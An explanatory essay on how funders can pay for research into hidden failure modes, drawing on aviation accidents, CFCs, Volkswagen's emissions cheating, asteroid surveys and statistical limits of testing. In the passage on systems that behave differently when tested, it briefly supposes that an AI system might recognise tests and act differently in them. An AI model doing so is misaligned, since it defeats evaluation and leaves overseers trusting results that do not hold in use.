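# Funding research into technologies whose failure modes cannot be observed in advance

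## Why some failures cannot be seen before deployment

How well governments, foundations and companies can choose which safety research to fund depends a good deal on whether anyone can observe the danger before it does damage. An asteroid on course for the Earth already exists, so astronomers can find it, compute its orbit and estimate the chance of an impact, as they did for asteroid 2024 YR4 after its discovery in December 2024. Further observations make the estimate more precise. But the worst weakness of a new type of airliner may be a pattern of cracking that begins only after nineteen years of short flights in salt air. No cracks exist when the designers finish their drawings, and funders have to pay for research into the cracking before there is any to observe.

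A *failure mode* is a way in which a system can go wrong, such as a skin panel cracking, a valve sticking, or a program misreading a sensor. *Deployment* is the use of a system in the real world, outside the tests that its makers believe they can contain. A *hidden failure* is a dangerous failure mode that feasible tests before deployment are unlikely to reveal. A tester with unlimited time and money would find many more failures. An *observation-first domain* is a field in which the hazard already exists and people can measure it before it causes harm. Planetary defence, the effort to find and deflect asteroids, is an example. *Observation-led prioritisation*, which funds work on dangers in proportion to the harm or hazard already measured, works tolerably well for asteroids but very badly for hidden failures.

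### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

An insurer with records of ten thousand house fires can predict roughly how many houses will burn next year, though not which ones. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), called this measurable kind of uncertainty "risk" and reserved the word "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot be measured. The maker of the first aircraft of a new design mostly faces uncertainty in Knight's sense, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a failure rate.

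A funder can face *deep uncertainty*. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy from the research organisation RAND, defines this as a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that relate the main forces at work, the probabilities to put into those models, and the value to place on the outcomes.

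Particle colliders are an unusually pure case of a technology whose possible failure could not be observed in advance. Before new machines started up at Brookhaven in New York and at CERN near Geneva, a few physicists took seriously the possibility that collisions of heavy nuclei might set off a process that destroyed the Earth, while others thought this highly implausible or impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, recounts that comparisons with better-known processes yielded only very weak upper bounds on the probability. The experiments went ahead and nothing happened. The article says this can be read as either a well-run risk assessment or luck.

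It also helps to sort uncertainty by what would reduce it. In *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020) borrow a scheme from statistics for computer scientists trying to foresee the effects of their work. The three kinds of uncertainty are chance, which study cannot remove, missing information, which study can supply, and doubt about whether the model contains the right things. In their example, researchers forecasting how faked videos might affect an election cannot consider what the videos might do on social media if their model of society leaves it out. Hidden failures often involve the third kind of uncertainty, which is awkward for a funder because more measurement helps only if somebody thinks to measure the missing thing.

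### Six reasons why a failure stays hidden

The simplest reason is that some failures are rare. A severe nuclear accident has a low probability at any one plant in a given year, and most people and institutions that work with reactors will never experience one. The United States has had one large-scale failure of a commercial reactor, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators learn from smaller, more frequent faults, but a clean record is weak evidence about the worst case. The rarer the failure, the more trials are needed to observe it, and the number soon exceeds what any test programme can run.

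Other failures appear only at full scale. Engineers can measure one car's exhaust precisely without producing any smog, because photochemical smog forms only when many cars release exhaust into the same sunlit air. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles's smog to cars only in the 1950s, when the cars were already on the road. Solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, has a more severe version of this problem, since a field trial small enough to be harmless is also too small to show how the climate would respond.

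The setting of a test can matter as much as its size. In the early 1960s the biologist Rachel Carson drew public attention to the ecological harm caused by fat-soluble organic chemicals, including pesticides, as they build up in animals' bodies. A predator that eats contaminated prey adds the prey's accumulated dose to its own. A laboratory toxicity test on one species does not include a food chain, so a tester could measure the poison accurately and still miss how it would reach predators such as birds.

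A fourth group of failures arises inside the system, and two sociologists have given different accounts of why tests miss them. Every large system runs with small faults, such as stuck valves and blown fuses, and engineers rightly tolerate each one. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system with millions of interacting parts has billions of possible coincidences among its small faults, so some billion-to-one coincidence is close to inevitable. He called the result a normal accident, using "normal" to mean inevitable rather than common.

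*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer 2010) retells the accident at Three Mile Island, which was Perrow's model case. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water. Backup valves that should have taken over happened to be closed. A light in the control room showed that they were closed, but a tag hanging from a switch covered it. Then a relief valve stuck, while its indicator suggested that it had worked. A valve engineer would have learned nothing about valves from any of this. An engineer could have designed a near-perfect valve to prevent this particular sequence of failures, but could not have designed every component in the plant to that standard.

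Perrow thought such accidents were most likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. He called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in unfamiliar ways, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next quickly and automatically, leaving people little room to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so the physics department can carry on if the sociology department collapses. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple.

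John Downer defines an *epistemic accident* as one that happens because a technological assumption proves wrong even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 on a short flight between Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. The plane had climbed to 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot length of the upper fuselage tore away. The pilots landed the aircraft, but one flight attendant died.

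The designers had planned for a torn fuselage. They had divided the skin into panels ten inches square, bounded by straps that were supposed to turn a crack aside, so that a rupture would open one panel like a flap and let the pressure out gently. They allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. They also tested the design, in two ways that bear directly on the accident:

- Because they believed that the largest ruptures would come from a broken engine blade, they drove two 15-inch blades into a fully pressurised section. The punctures stayed under 40 inches and the skin flapped open as intended.
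- Because they believed that fatigue depends on how often a cabin is pressurised, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal. No major cracks appeared.

Both results were correct, but neither covered the way the aircraft actually failed. On flight 243, salt water had crept between sheets of aluminium that the factory had bonded imperfectly. Corrosion forced the sheets apart and loaded the rivets, and tiny cracks grew outwards from a whole row of rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but thought none could grow to 40 inches between inspections. That may well have been true of a single crack, but many short cracks along the rivet line suddenly joined into one long one, and the straps did not stop it. The test fuselage was new, dry and properly bonded. Boeing later retested an old airframe, but it was also properly bonded and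 had not spent its life flying around Hawaii.

This failure may not have been entirely hidden. The official investigators faulted the airline's maintenance programme, and the industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that led to cracking. Researchers in an older tradition of disaster studies, begun by the British sociologist Barry Turner in the 1970s, also find unheeded warnings before nearly every accident they examine. Downer replies that the warnings stand out only in hindsight, and that experts saw the cracks but had no reason to be alarmed. He seems to be right about Boeing's belief on crack growth, since Boeing tested it and the results agreed. His stronger claim, that such accidents are unavoidable, is harder to accept from this case, because Boeing could have tested a corroded, badly bonded fuselage, though it had no reason to. Not every disaster is of this kind. Perrow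 himself did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents.

The two accounts imply different funding priorities. A given normal accident will probably never repeat itself and teaches engineers little, so research on any one chain of faults has little value. It is better to fund simpler designs, looser coupling and *containment*, which means measures that limit the harm from a failure whatever its cause. An epistemic accident, by contrast, will recur until somebody finds the false belief behind it. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months of each other because stress gathered at the corners of their square windows, and investigators worked this out only after the second loss. Exposing such a belief early protects every aircraft built on it. Before a failure can be seen, a funder can still look for the complexity and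 coupling that Perrow describes, and for the distance between a design and past experience that Downer describes. Neither sociologist provides a good scale for measuring these, as Downer concedes about his own.

A fifth reason is that harm can appear long after deployment. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930, partly because the gases do not burn or poison people. In the 1970s, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. By then, manufacturers had been producing CFCs for four decades. No test on a refrigerator could have shown the damage, because it occurs in the stratosphere, which the gases take years to reach.

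Finally, a system may behave differently when someone tests it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect laboratory tests, and then switched on the full emission controls. On the road, the same cars emitted up to forty times the American limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an AI system that can recognise a test might come to behave differently in one without anyone programming it to. In either case, more testing of the usual sort does not help, because every test produces the same reassuring result.

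### The Collingridge dilemma

Some failures show themselves only after deployment, when they are often hard to correct. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could still change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms have sunk capital into the technology, users have arranged their lives around it, and both will defend it. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (De Jong, 2025) calls the two halves of this dilemma an early knowledge problem and a late power problem.

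Research money mainly helps with the knowledge problem. It can pay for the toxicologist, the atmospheric chemist or the old fuselage some years before anyone would otherwise have paid for them, while designs are still cheap to change. The power to change a technology depends on legal authority, administrative capacity and political support, which a research grant does not provide.

Research funding can help with the power problem to a limited extent by paying for designs that stay easy to correct. Collingridge favoured technologies made up of many small units, with low fixed costs and short lead times, over a few huge installations, accepting the loss of some economies of scale. De Jong raises two difficulties with this. Designers need some idea of what will go wrong to build in the right kind of flexibility, which brings back the knowledge problem. Some harms could also occur before anyone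 can adjust the technology. For example, a large quantum computer could undermine present security protocols through its core capability, however adaptable it was in other respects.

Early knowledge does not always lead to early action. The fisheries scholars Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued that when the safe catch is uncertain, political pressure leads people to favor optimistic estimates and overfish despite the laws. How a funder spreads its money also matters, because a field with one well-funded expert can produce a great deal of research and still be wrong for a long time. Genus and Stirling recall Collingridge's example of lead in the 1930s, when an erroneous limit for safe exposure came to be set by the findings of one leading authority.

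Still, the dilemma is less severe than its strongest wording implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience and finds that rich democracies have controlled many technological risks rather well. Often a new technology did harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. In nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge was poor, but control was strong because a fairly small number of competent organisations could build in many layers of redundancy. The hardest cases nearly all involved a newly discovered mechanism of harm, as with smog and CFCs. The article concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does. This can guide funders who might otherwise spread money across whatever is new.

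### Why money that follows measured harm arrives too late

Observation-led prioritisation can be written as a formula. Let B be the budget and m the harm or hazard already measured for each danger. Danger i then receives

B × m_i / (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n).

For a hidden failure, m is zero, so its share is zero. The formula does not include the probability of the failure or the size of the loss, so neither affects the share.

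Suppose that one familiar danger kills 60 people a year, another kills 40, and a new technology has a one per cent chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000. The new technology's expected toll is 100 deaths a year, as many as the other two combined. But a funder who divides the budget in proportion to recorded deaths splits it 60 to 40 between the familiar dangers and gives the new technology nothing. If the accident then happens and the funder counts only that year's deaths, the new technology's share jumps to 99 per cent. Using a longer record may not help, because there is about a 60 per cent chance that fifty years pass without an accident, and the share would stay at zero throughout.

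The zero also tends to persist, because a danger with no measurements gets no funding, and without funding nobody measures it. Planetary defence is an exception because the formula counts measured hazard as well as measured harm, and astronomers can measure the hazard with telescopes before anyone is hurt. For hidden failures, funding and measurement usually begin only after people are harmed.

Societies have sometimes accepted learning about a technology's failures only after deploying it. Civil aviation became as safe as it is largely through its accidents, and the head of the American aviation regulator told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was a matter of fifty to seventy years. Downer's later book, *Rational Accidents*, starts from the puzzle that such reliability ought to be impossible, given the limits of tests and models. Learning by accident was bearable because after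 each crash, terrible as it was, the rest of the world could still investigate it and ground the fleet. The same method fails where the first failure is irreversible or too large to absorb. The *UCLA Law Review* article similarly counts its own success stories as successes only if nature does not collapse suddenly in the meantime.

Funders have good reason to demand a stated mechanism and a way to check it before paying for work on an unseen danger. A funder who abandons measurement altogether has no defence against whoever tells the most frightening story. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, whose criticism de Jong reports, also objected that people who study the ethics of new technology treat an "if" as though it had already come true, and so draw effort away from pressing problems towards unlikely ones. These concerns make a respectable case for relying on what people have measured, but they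 do not justify spending nothing on unseen dangers, which would amount to a confident forecast that the failure will never happen.

### How far out of sight

Whether a failure can be observed in advance is a matter of degree. A convenient measure is the *detection probability*, d, which is the chance that a test reveals a dangerous failure mode if the system has one. Hidden failures have a low d, but d can usually change.

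The chance of detecting a flaw before it causes a failure depends on the instruments, the theory and the test conditions. Aluminium alloys accumulate fatigue long before they crack, through atomic-scale changes that maintenance engineers cannot detect, and they keep their original strength until cracking starts. Modern inspection methods can detect a crack once it is about 0.04 inches long. The chance of finding one half that length is close to zero, though a finer instrument would raise it. Better theory can also improve detection without a new instrument. After Aloha Airlines flight 243, engineers knew that a row of tiny cracks along a rivet line could join up, and a crew that looks for such a row is far more likely to recognise one than a crew with the same tools was in 1987. Changing the test conditions can help too. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between Volkswagen's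 laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

What tests can reveal before deployment also depends on money. Downer describes the ideal fatigue test as one that would run for decades on hundreds or thousands of aircraft, in every combination of climate and manufacturing flaw. Such a test is physically possible, but no manufacturer could afford it. The stage of development matters as well, since engineers can learn things from a prototype that they cannot learn from a drawing, and de Jong argues for matching the questions people ask to the maturity of the technology. Funders are therefore partly paying to expand what tests can reveal, and the cost varies considerably with the reason a failure is hidden. A finer crack detector costs relatively little, whereas no device on the market can list the billion possible coincidences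 in a reactor.

A funder who suspects a hidden failure therefore starts by finding out what anyone can learn before deployment, and then estimates the risk without a record of past failures. Next, the funder sets the budget, chooses which research to support and divides the money among the projects. The funder then decides when to spend and in what stages, and finally judges whether the money did any good.

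## How research is funded where observation comes first

Planetary defence is among the most favourable cases for funders of safety research. Funding covers three steps. Astronomers first survey the sky for near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth. They then observe the worrying ones again to calculate their orbits more precisely. If they found one on course to hit the Earth, governments would pay for a mission to deflect it. The result of each step shows whether the next is necessary, and no one has yet needed to deflect an object except as a test.

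### Counting the asteroids

In 1998 the US Congress set NASA the goal of finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, roughly the size at which an impact could have global effects. NASA met the goal a little late. By September 2011 astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93 per cent, according to Open Philanthropy (2013), an American grant-maker that was considering whether to fund the field. In 2005 Congress added the harder goal of finding 90 per cent of those over 140 metres by 2020. The share found was still only 44 per cent in May 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025).

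The estimate of 981 includes 70 asteroids that nobody had seen. Astronomers made it by treating an infrared survey of the whole sky as a sample. Roughly, if nine out of ten large asteroids in a new survey are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about nine-tenths complete. A funder therefore knows roughly how much work remains. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives a total of around 25,000 asteroids over 140 metres, which would leave some 14,000 to find.

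Many of the undiscovered asteroids reflect little sunlight, so telescopes that rely on reflected light tend to miss them. Others stay hidden in the glare of the Sun. To find them, NASA plans to use NEO Surveyor, a space telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across that will look for the heat asteroids give off. NASA expects it to find at least two-thirds of the unknown objects over 140 metres in five years, which would raise the share found from 44 to about 81 per cent. Amy Mainzer, who leads the project, told Congress that the share could reach 90 per cent ten to twelve years after deployment. NASA thinks reaching 90 per cent would take at least thirty years without the telescope. Even with it, astronomers will probably not reach the 2020 goal until the late 2030s.

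In May 2026 NASA said that NEO Surveyor was in integration and testing and would launch no earlier than September 2027. That is ahead of the June 2028 date it had promised Congress. The mission costs about $1.2 billion, according to *NASA'dan Dünya için hayati karar*, from the Turkish news outlet TGRT Haber.

One telescope, NEO Surveyor, takes up most of NASA's planetary defence budget. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) lists $296.7 million for planetary defence in 2024, a little over one per cent of the agency's spending, of which $255.7 million went to the telescope. For 2026 the White House requested $304.2 million, including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor. Kiraly (2026), in *You just saved NASA's budget*, reports that Congress gave the telescope $300 million. The White House's 2027 request would cut NASA's science funding by 46 per cent but still fund NEO Surveyor,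 according to Dreier (2026) in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. A House committee then recommended $283.7 million for the telescope, according to Villafranca (2026) in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*. In 2025 NASA projected that total planetary defence funding would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, with the telescope built.

Large sums came only after most of the period Congress had allowed was over, although the size of the task was known earlier. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, estimated that reaching the second goal even by 2030 would take $50 million a year. Three years later Open Philanthropy found that the government was spending about $20 million a year.

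### How much risk is left, and what it costs to remove

For each size of asteroid, analysts estimate the remaining risk by multiplying how often one strikes, the share that astronomers have not yet tracked, and how many people an impact would kill. The National Research Council's 2010 report, which Open Philanthropy quotes, estimated about 91 deaths a year worldwide, down from more than 1,000 before the surveys. This figure averages a few enormous disasters over a very long period in which hardly any year has such deaths. About half of it came from kilometre-sized asteroids not yet catalogued.

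Scientists know how often asteroid impacts happen much better than they know how many people they would kill. In an earlier estimate based on a 2003 NASA study, the planetary scientist Clark Chapman put the remaining risk at 155 deaths a year, with a range from 36 to 813. Most of that range came from uncertainty about how destructive a giant impact would be.

The estimate of expected deaths fell from 1,000 to 91 because astronomers learnt that hundreds of large asteroids were going to miss. A survey saves lives only if it finds an asteroid that will hit and somebody then acts on the finding, so the drop in expected deaths is an upper limit on the number of lives the survey can be expected to save.

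The astronomer Alan Harris, who did the Council's calculation, later questioned whether further surveys were worth their cost as insurance. In a 2012 talk that Open Philanthropy cites, he estimated that sixteen more years of searching would cost about a billion dollars and lower the risk from 64 deaths a year to 33. A report of the talk put the cost at about $2 million per death avoided, which seems to count 31 deaths avoided a year for sixteen years. But astronomers can usually predict an asteroid's path for about a century, and counting deaths avoided over a hundred years would lower the cost to about $320,000 each. Allowing for the chance that a deflection fails would raise it.

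Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, a working draft from the Global Priorities Institute, does include that chance. Newberry begins by asking how much people would pay to learn a survey's results, and arrives at this formula:

cost per life saved = cost of survey ÷ (P × D × A)

For past surveys of asteroids more than a kilometre across, Newberry uses a cost of $600 million, a 1 in 5,000 probability of an impact in the next century (P), 1.9 billion deaths if one occurs (D), and a 1 in 20 chance that early detection averts them (A). On these figures, the surveys save 19,000 lives in expectation, at about $31,600 per life.

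After those surveys, the chance of such an impact is nearer 1 in 120,000 a century. Newberry estimates that finding the last large asteroids would cost $1.2 billion, or about $75,000 per life saved. This estimate is not comparable with the first because it leaves out A, the 1 in 20 factor. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, nearly fifty times that of the earlier work. That is still well below the $9 million or so at which American government programmes value a life, but far above the $3,500 that Newberry gives for the most effective charities.

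The case for the early surveys looks strong on any of these figures, but the case for completing them is weaker and depends heavily on A. Newberry openly uses a placeholder for A because nobody has ever averted an impact. Newberry also repeats the calculation for human extinction. The results range from $18,000 per life to some 500 million lives per dollar, which is too wide a range for setting a budget, and they depend almost entirely on how many future people are counted.

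### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The most public test of the second step, refining orbits, was asteroid 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile, part of a NASA-funded network, first detected it on 27 December 2024. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* reports that the asteroid seemed harmless at first, but further observations gave a 1 per cent chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. At that threshold, NASA has to notify other American agencies and an international network of astronomers has to notify the United Nations, which neither had ever had to do before.

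By 18 February 2025 the odds of an impact had risen to 3.1 per cent. Three days later they had fallen to 0.36 per cent, TGRT Haber reported, citing SpaceNews. By the end of the month astronomers had ruled one out.

The odds of an asteroid impact often rise before they fall. After a few weeks of observations, the asteroid's position eight years later is still very uncertain, and the possible positions lie along a long, thin strip of space. The odds of an impact are roughly the share of that strip that the Earth covers. Each new observation shortens the strip, so as long as the Earth is still inside it, the Earth covers a larger share and the odds go up. Usually one end of the strip then moves past the Earth, and the odds drop to almost nothing.

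Suppose the strip is a million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so the odds are 1.3 per cent. New observations then shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres. There is a 40 per cent chance that the Earth is still inside, in which case the odds rise to 3.2 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance that it is outside, in which case they fall to zero. The average of the two outcomes is still 1.3 per cent, so a rise does not mean that the astronomers got the earlier figure wrong. (Real calculations also allow for the Earth's gravity and for some parts of the strip being likelier than others.)

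Astronomers had ruled out a collision with the Earth by the time asteroid 2024 YR4 faded from view in spring 2025, but they put the odds of it hitting the Moon in 2032 at 4.3 per cent. A lunar impact would not have harmed people on the ground, but debris might have damaged satellites, and there could be astronauts on the Moon by then. Astronomers did not expect to be able to observe the asteroid again until 2028.

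Astronomers found an earlier chance to observe the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope, which is far more sensitive than any telescope on the ground. Webb had already measured the asteroid's heat in 2025, which allowed astronomers to estimate its width at about 60 metres. In visible light, a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how astronomers identified two narrow windows in February 2026, when the asteroid would pass in front of stars whose positions they knew very precisely.

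*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports observations made on 18 and 26 February, when the asteroid was about 25 times fainter than ground-based telescopes can detect. The observations cut the uncertainty in the asteroid's position at the 2032 encounter by a factor of more than thirty. De Wit and colleagues now expect it to pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. The earlier uncertainty must therefore have been at least 24,000 kilometres, several times the Moon's width.

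Webb's observations answered the question two years sooner than any telescope on the ground could have, though it was designed to study distant galaxies, not for planetary defence. De Wit and colleagues expect this kind of follow-up to become a bottleneck, because new surveys will find many more objects a few tens of metres across, which quickly become too faint to see from the ground. A funder who pays only for surveys could end up with a long list of asteroids that each have a one per cent chance of hitting something, and no way to find out whether they will.

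### Deflection, and what the surveys miss

If asteroid 2024 YR4 had been heading for the Earth, eight years would have been too short to prepare a mission to deflect it, according to planetary defence experts cited by Scientific American. For a possible impact on the Moon, planners considered shattering the asteroid with a spacecraft, vaporising it with a nuclear device, or letting it hit.

Funders could not learn from telescope observations whether asteroid deflection, a new technology, would work, so NASA tested it on an asteroid that posed no threat. On 26 September 2022, in the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), NASA flew a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The collision changed Dimorphos's orbit. Testing on a real asteroid was useful because the push depends partly on how much rubble the collision throws off, which varies with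 what the asteroid is made of.

One success on one asteroid is still limited evidence. In a 2006 study quoted by Open Philanthropy, NASA warned that deflection campaigns might need to be 100 to 1,000 times more reliable than the space missions of the day. It also found that 30 to 80 per cent of potentially hazardous objects were in orbits beyond the reach of existing or planned launch systems. A handful of trials cannot demonstrate that level of reliability. So even in planetary defence, funders must eventually pay for a deflection system whose worst failures may not appear until it is needed.

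Some threats are also hard to detect in the first place. Long-period comets come from the far edge of the solar system and are extremely hard to see except during their brief time near the Sun, so they arrive with little warning. In 2003 NASA's advisers put the threat from comets at about 1 per cent of that from asteroids and advised spending the available money on asteroids. Astronomers have since found nearly all the large asteroids, and Newberry now puts the chance of a catastrophic comet impact at around 1 in 120,000 a century, about the same as for the asteroids not yet found. The two estimates do not quite agree, since 1 per cent of the original asteroid risk would be closer to 1 in 500,000. Comets now make up a larger share of the remaining risk because the risk from undiscovered asteroids has fallen, but detecting comets would cost considerably more.

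Small objects are the other gap. In 2013, a rock less than 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the shock wave put more than a thousand people in hospital, as Julia Busiek recounts in an article for the University of California. In 1908, one about 50 metres across flattened over 800 square miles of Siberian forest. Astronomers do not know where most objects of this size are. 2024 YR4, at 60 metres, is well below the 140 metres in the goal Congress set.

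### The value of information

Newberry's starting question, what it would be worth to learn a survey's result, applies to any test. The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because of what a study or test may show. If C₀ is the expected cost of the best choice without the information, and C₁ is the expected cost when the choice can depend on the result, then

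value of information = C₀ − C₁.

The price of the test itself is left out, so the value is also the most that anyone should pay for it.

Suppose a danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real. If it is real and nobody acts, it will cost 100, but spending 10 would avert it for certain. Without a test, doing nothing costs 5 on average and averting the danger costs 10, so doing nothing is better.

Now suppose there is a test that never gives a false alarm and has a detection probability of d. It raises an alarm with probability 0.05 × d. The decision-maker then spends 10 instead of losing 100 and so saves 90. After a clean result the best choice is still to do nothing, just as it was before, so the test makes no difference in that case. Its value is therefore

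0.05 × d × 90 = 4.5 × d.

A good test, with a d of 0.95, is worth about 4.3, while a poor one, with a d of 0.05, is worth about 0.2. If each costs 1 to run, a funder should pay for only the good test.

The two tests also differ in how much reassurance they give. After a clean result, the probability that the danger is real is

0.05 × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − 0.05 × d).

The good test lowers the 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, but the poor test lowers it only to 4.8 per cent. Someone who takes the poor test's result as proof of safety has learnt almost nothing and is now less careful.

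A poor test can be worth nothing. If the danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real, doing nothing costs 20 on average, so spending the 10 straight away is better. A clean result from the good test lowers the chance to about 1 per cent, so the decision-maker can keep the money, and the test is worth 7.1. A clean result from the poor test lowers it only to about 19 per cent, so the decision-maker would spend the 10 whatever the test showed.

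A test's value also depends on being able to act on its result. If spending the 10 gave only a 1 in 20 chance of averting the danger, as in Newberry's placeholder, it would save 5 on average. It would not be worth spending even after an alarm, so the good test would also be worth nothing. There was too little time to deflect 2024 YR4, so a firm prediction of an impact would have been useful mainly because people could have left the area.

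### What a new technology lacks

Surveying asteroids works as well as it does because of four features of the hazard:

- It already exists, unlike the cracks in an airliner that nobody has built yet.
- It follows laws that astronomers know. Gravity determines almost all of an asteroid's path, so more observations reliably give a better forecast. A model of a new technology may leave out the mechanism that does the harm.
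- It does not react to being watched, whereas Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in a test.
- It usually gives warning. Astronomers had eight years' notice of the possible impact of 2024 YR4. A new system may fail on its first day of use, or run for decades and then fail within minutes.

Some technologies have one or two of these features. Because the reactions followed known laws, chemists could work out that CFCs destroy ozone, and engineers can inspect old airliners for the kind of damage that new ones may suffer later. Testing has better prospects in such cases, and research that raises d can improve them further. But astronomers can also estimate how many asteroids they have not found, whereas nobody knows how many dangerous failure modes a new aircraft or drug has. Nobody can therefore say that testers have found 44 per cent of them, and a funder cannot easily tell whether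 a run of clean tests means that few are left or that the tests are poor.

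## Working out what testing can show before deployment

Nobody can count the dangerous failure modes in a new system, but a funder can calculate how much a clean run of tests would be worth before paying for it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Name the reason why the failure might stay hidden.
2. State the highest failure rate that would be tolerable.
3. Calculate how much testing, without a single failure, would show that the true rate is no higher.
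4. If nobody can do that much testing, stop buying tests for that purpose.

More trials help only when a failure is hidden because it is rare, which is why the first step matters. Ten thousand measurements of one car's exhaust would not have revealed smog, and repeating Boeing's fatigue test would not have revealed the cracking on Aloha Airlines flight 243. The fourth step applies the value of information, under which a test that cannot change the decision is worth nothing.

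### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of its trials. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this drops to 5 per cent at the point where n × p is about 3. So after n clean trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that

failure rate < 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were any higher, a test run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

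If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, the rule puts the rate of liver failure below 1 in 1,000. That may be good enough for a drug that treats a deadly cancer. It is much less reassuring for a headache pill that ten million people will take, because 10,000 cases of liver failure would be consistent with the trial. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in the trial, so the detection probability, d, is 26 per cent. Raising d to 95 per cent would take about 30,000 patients.

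The gap is wider for software, because people may use it far more often than anyone can test it. A system that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still fail up to 300,000 times if customers then use it a billion times.

A funder can also use the rule to work out how many trials are needed. If k failures would be tolerable over N uses, the tolerable rate is k/N, and showing that the system meets it takes 3N/k trials without a failure. If 300 failures over the system's lifetime would be acceptable, the number of trials needed is 1 per cent of the number of lifetime uses, but if only one failure would be acceptable, it is three times that number of uses.

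All of this assumes that testers notice every failure and that each situation comes up as often in testing as it will in use. Drug trials often leave out pregnant women and people who take several other medicines, so 3,000 clean results are weak evidence about them. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes guidance software that worked dependably on the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it on the Ariane 5, where assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the rocket failed catastrophically. Software is especially sensitive to such changes because a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one, whereas a bridge that carries a 40-tonne lorry will also carry a 39-tonne one.

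### A billion clean hours

A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is not too strict. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure from any one critical system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

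They then asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should conclude from t₀ hours of testing without a failure. They began by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible. Clean hours make the high rates less plausible, and averaging over all the rates, weighted by how plausible they now are, gives

chance of surviving a further t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one, a 9 per cent chance of running for another 10,000, and a 0.1 per cent chance of running for another million. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it needs a billion failure-free hours of testing, which is about 114,000 years.

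Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic to assume a tester knows nothing about a program beforehand, so they also worked out how much prior confidence a tester would need. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and the tester needs to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior belief that would justify this conclusion, the tester already put the chance at 46 per cent before the test, which raised it by only four percentage points.

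Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached much the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and such systems cost so much that testers can rarely run more than ten.

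Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli estimate that testing would take about 1.3 years for a program that receives one input a day in use, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot save much time by running inputs faster.

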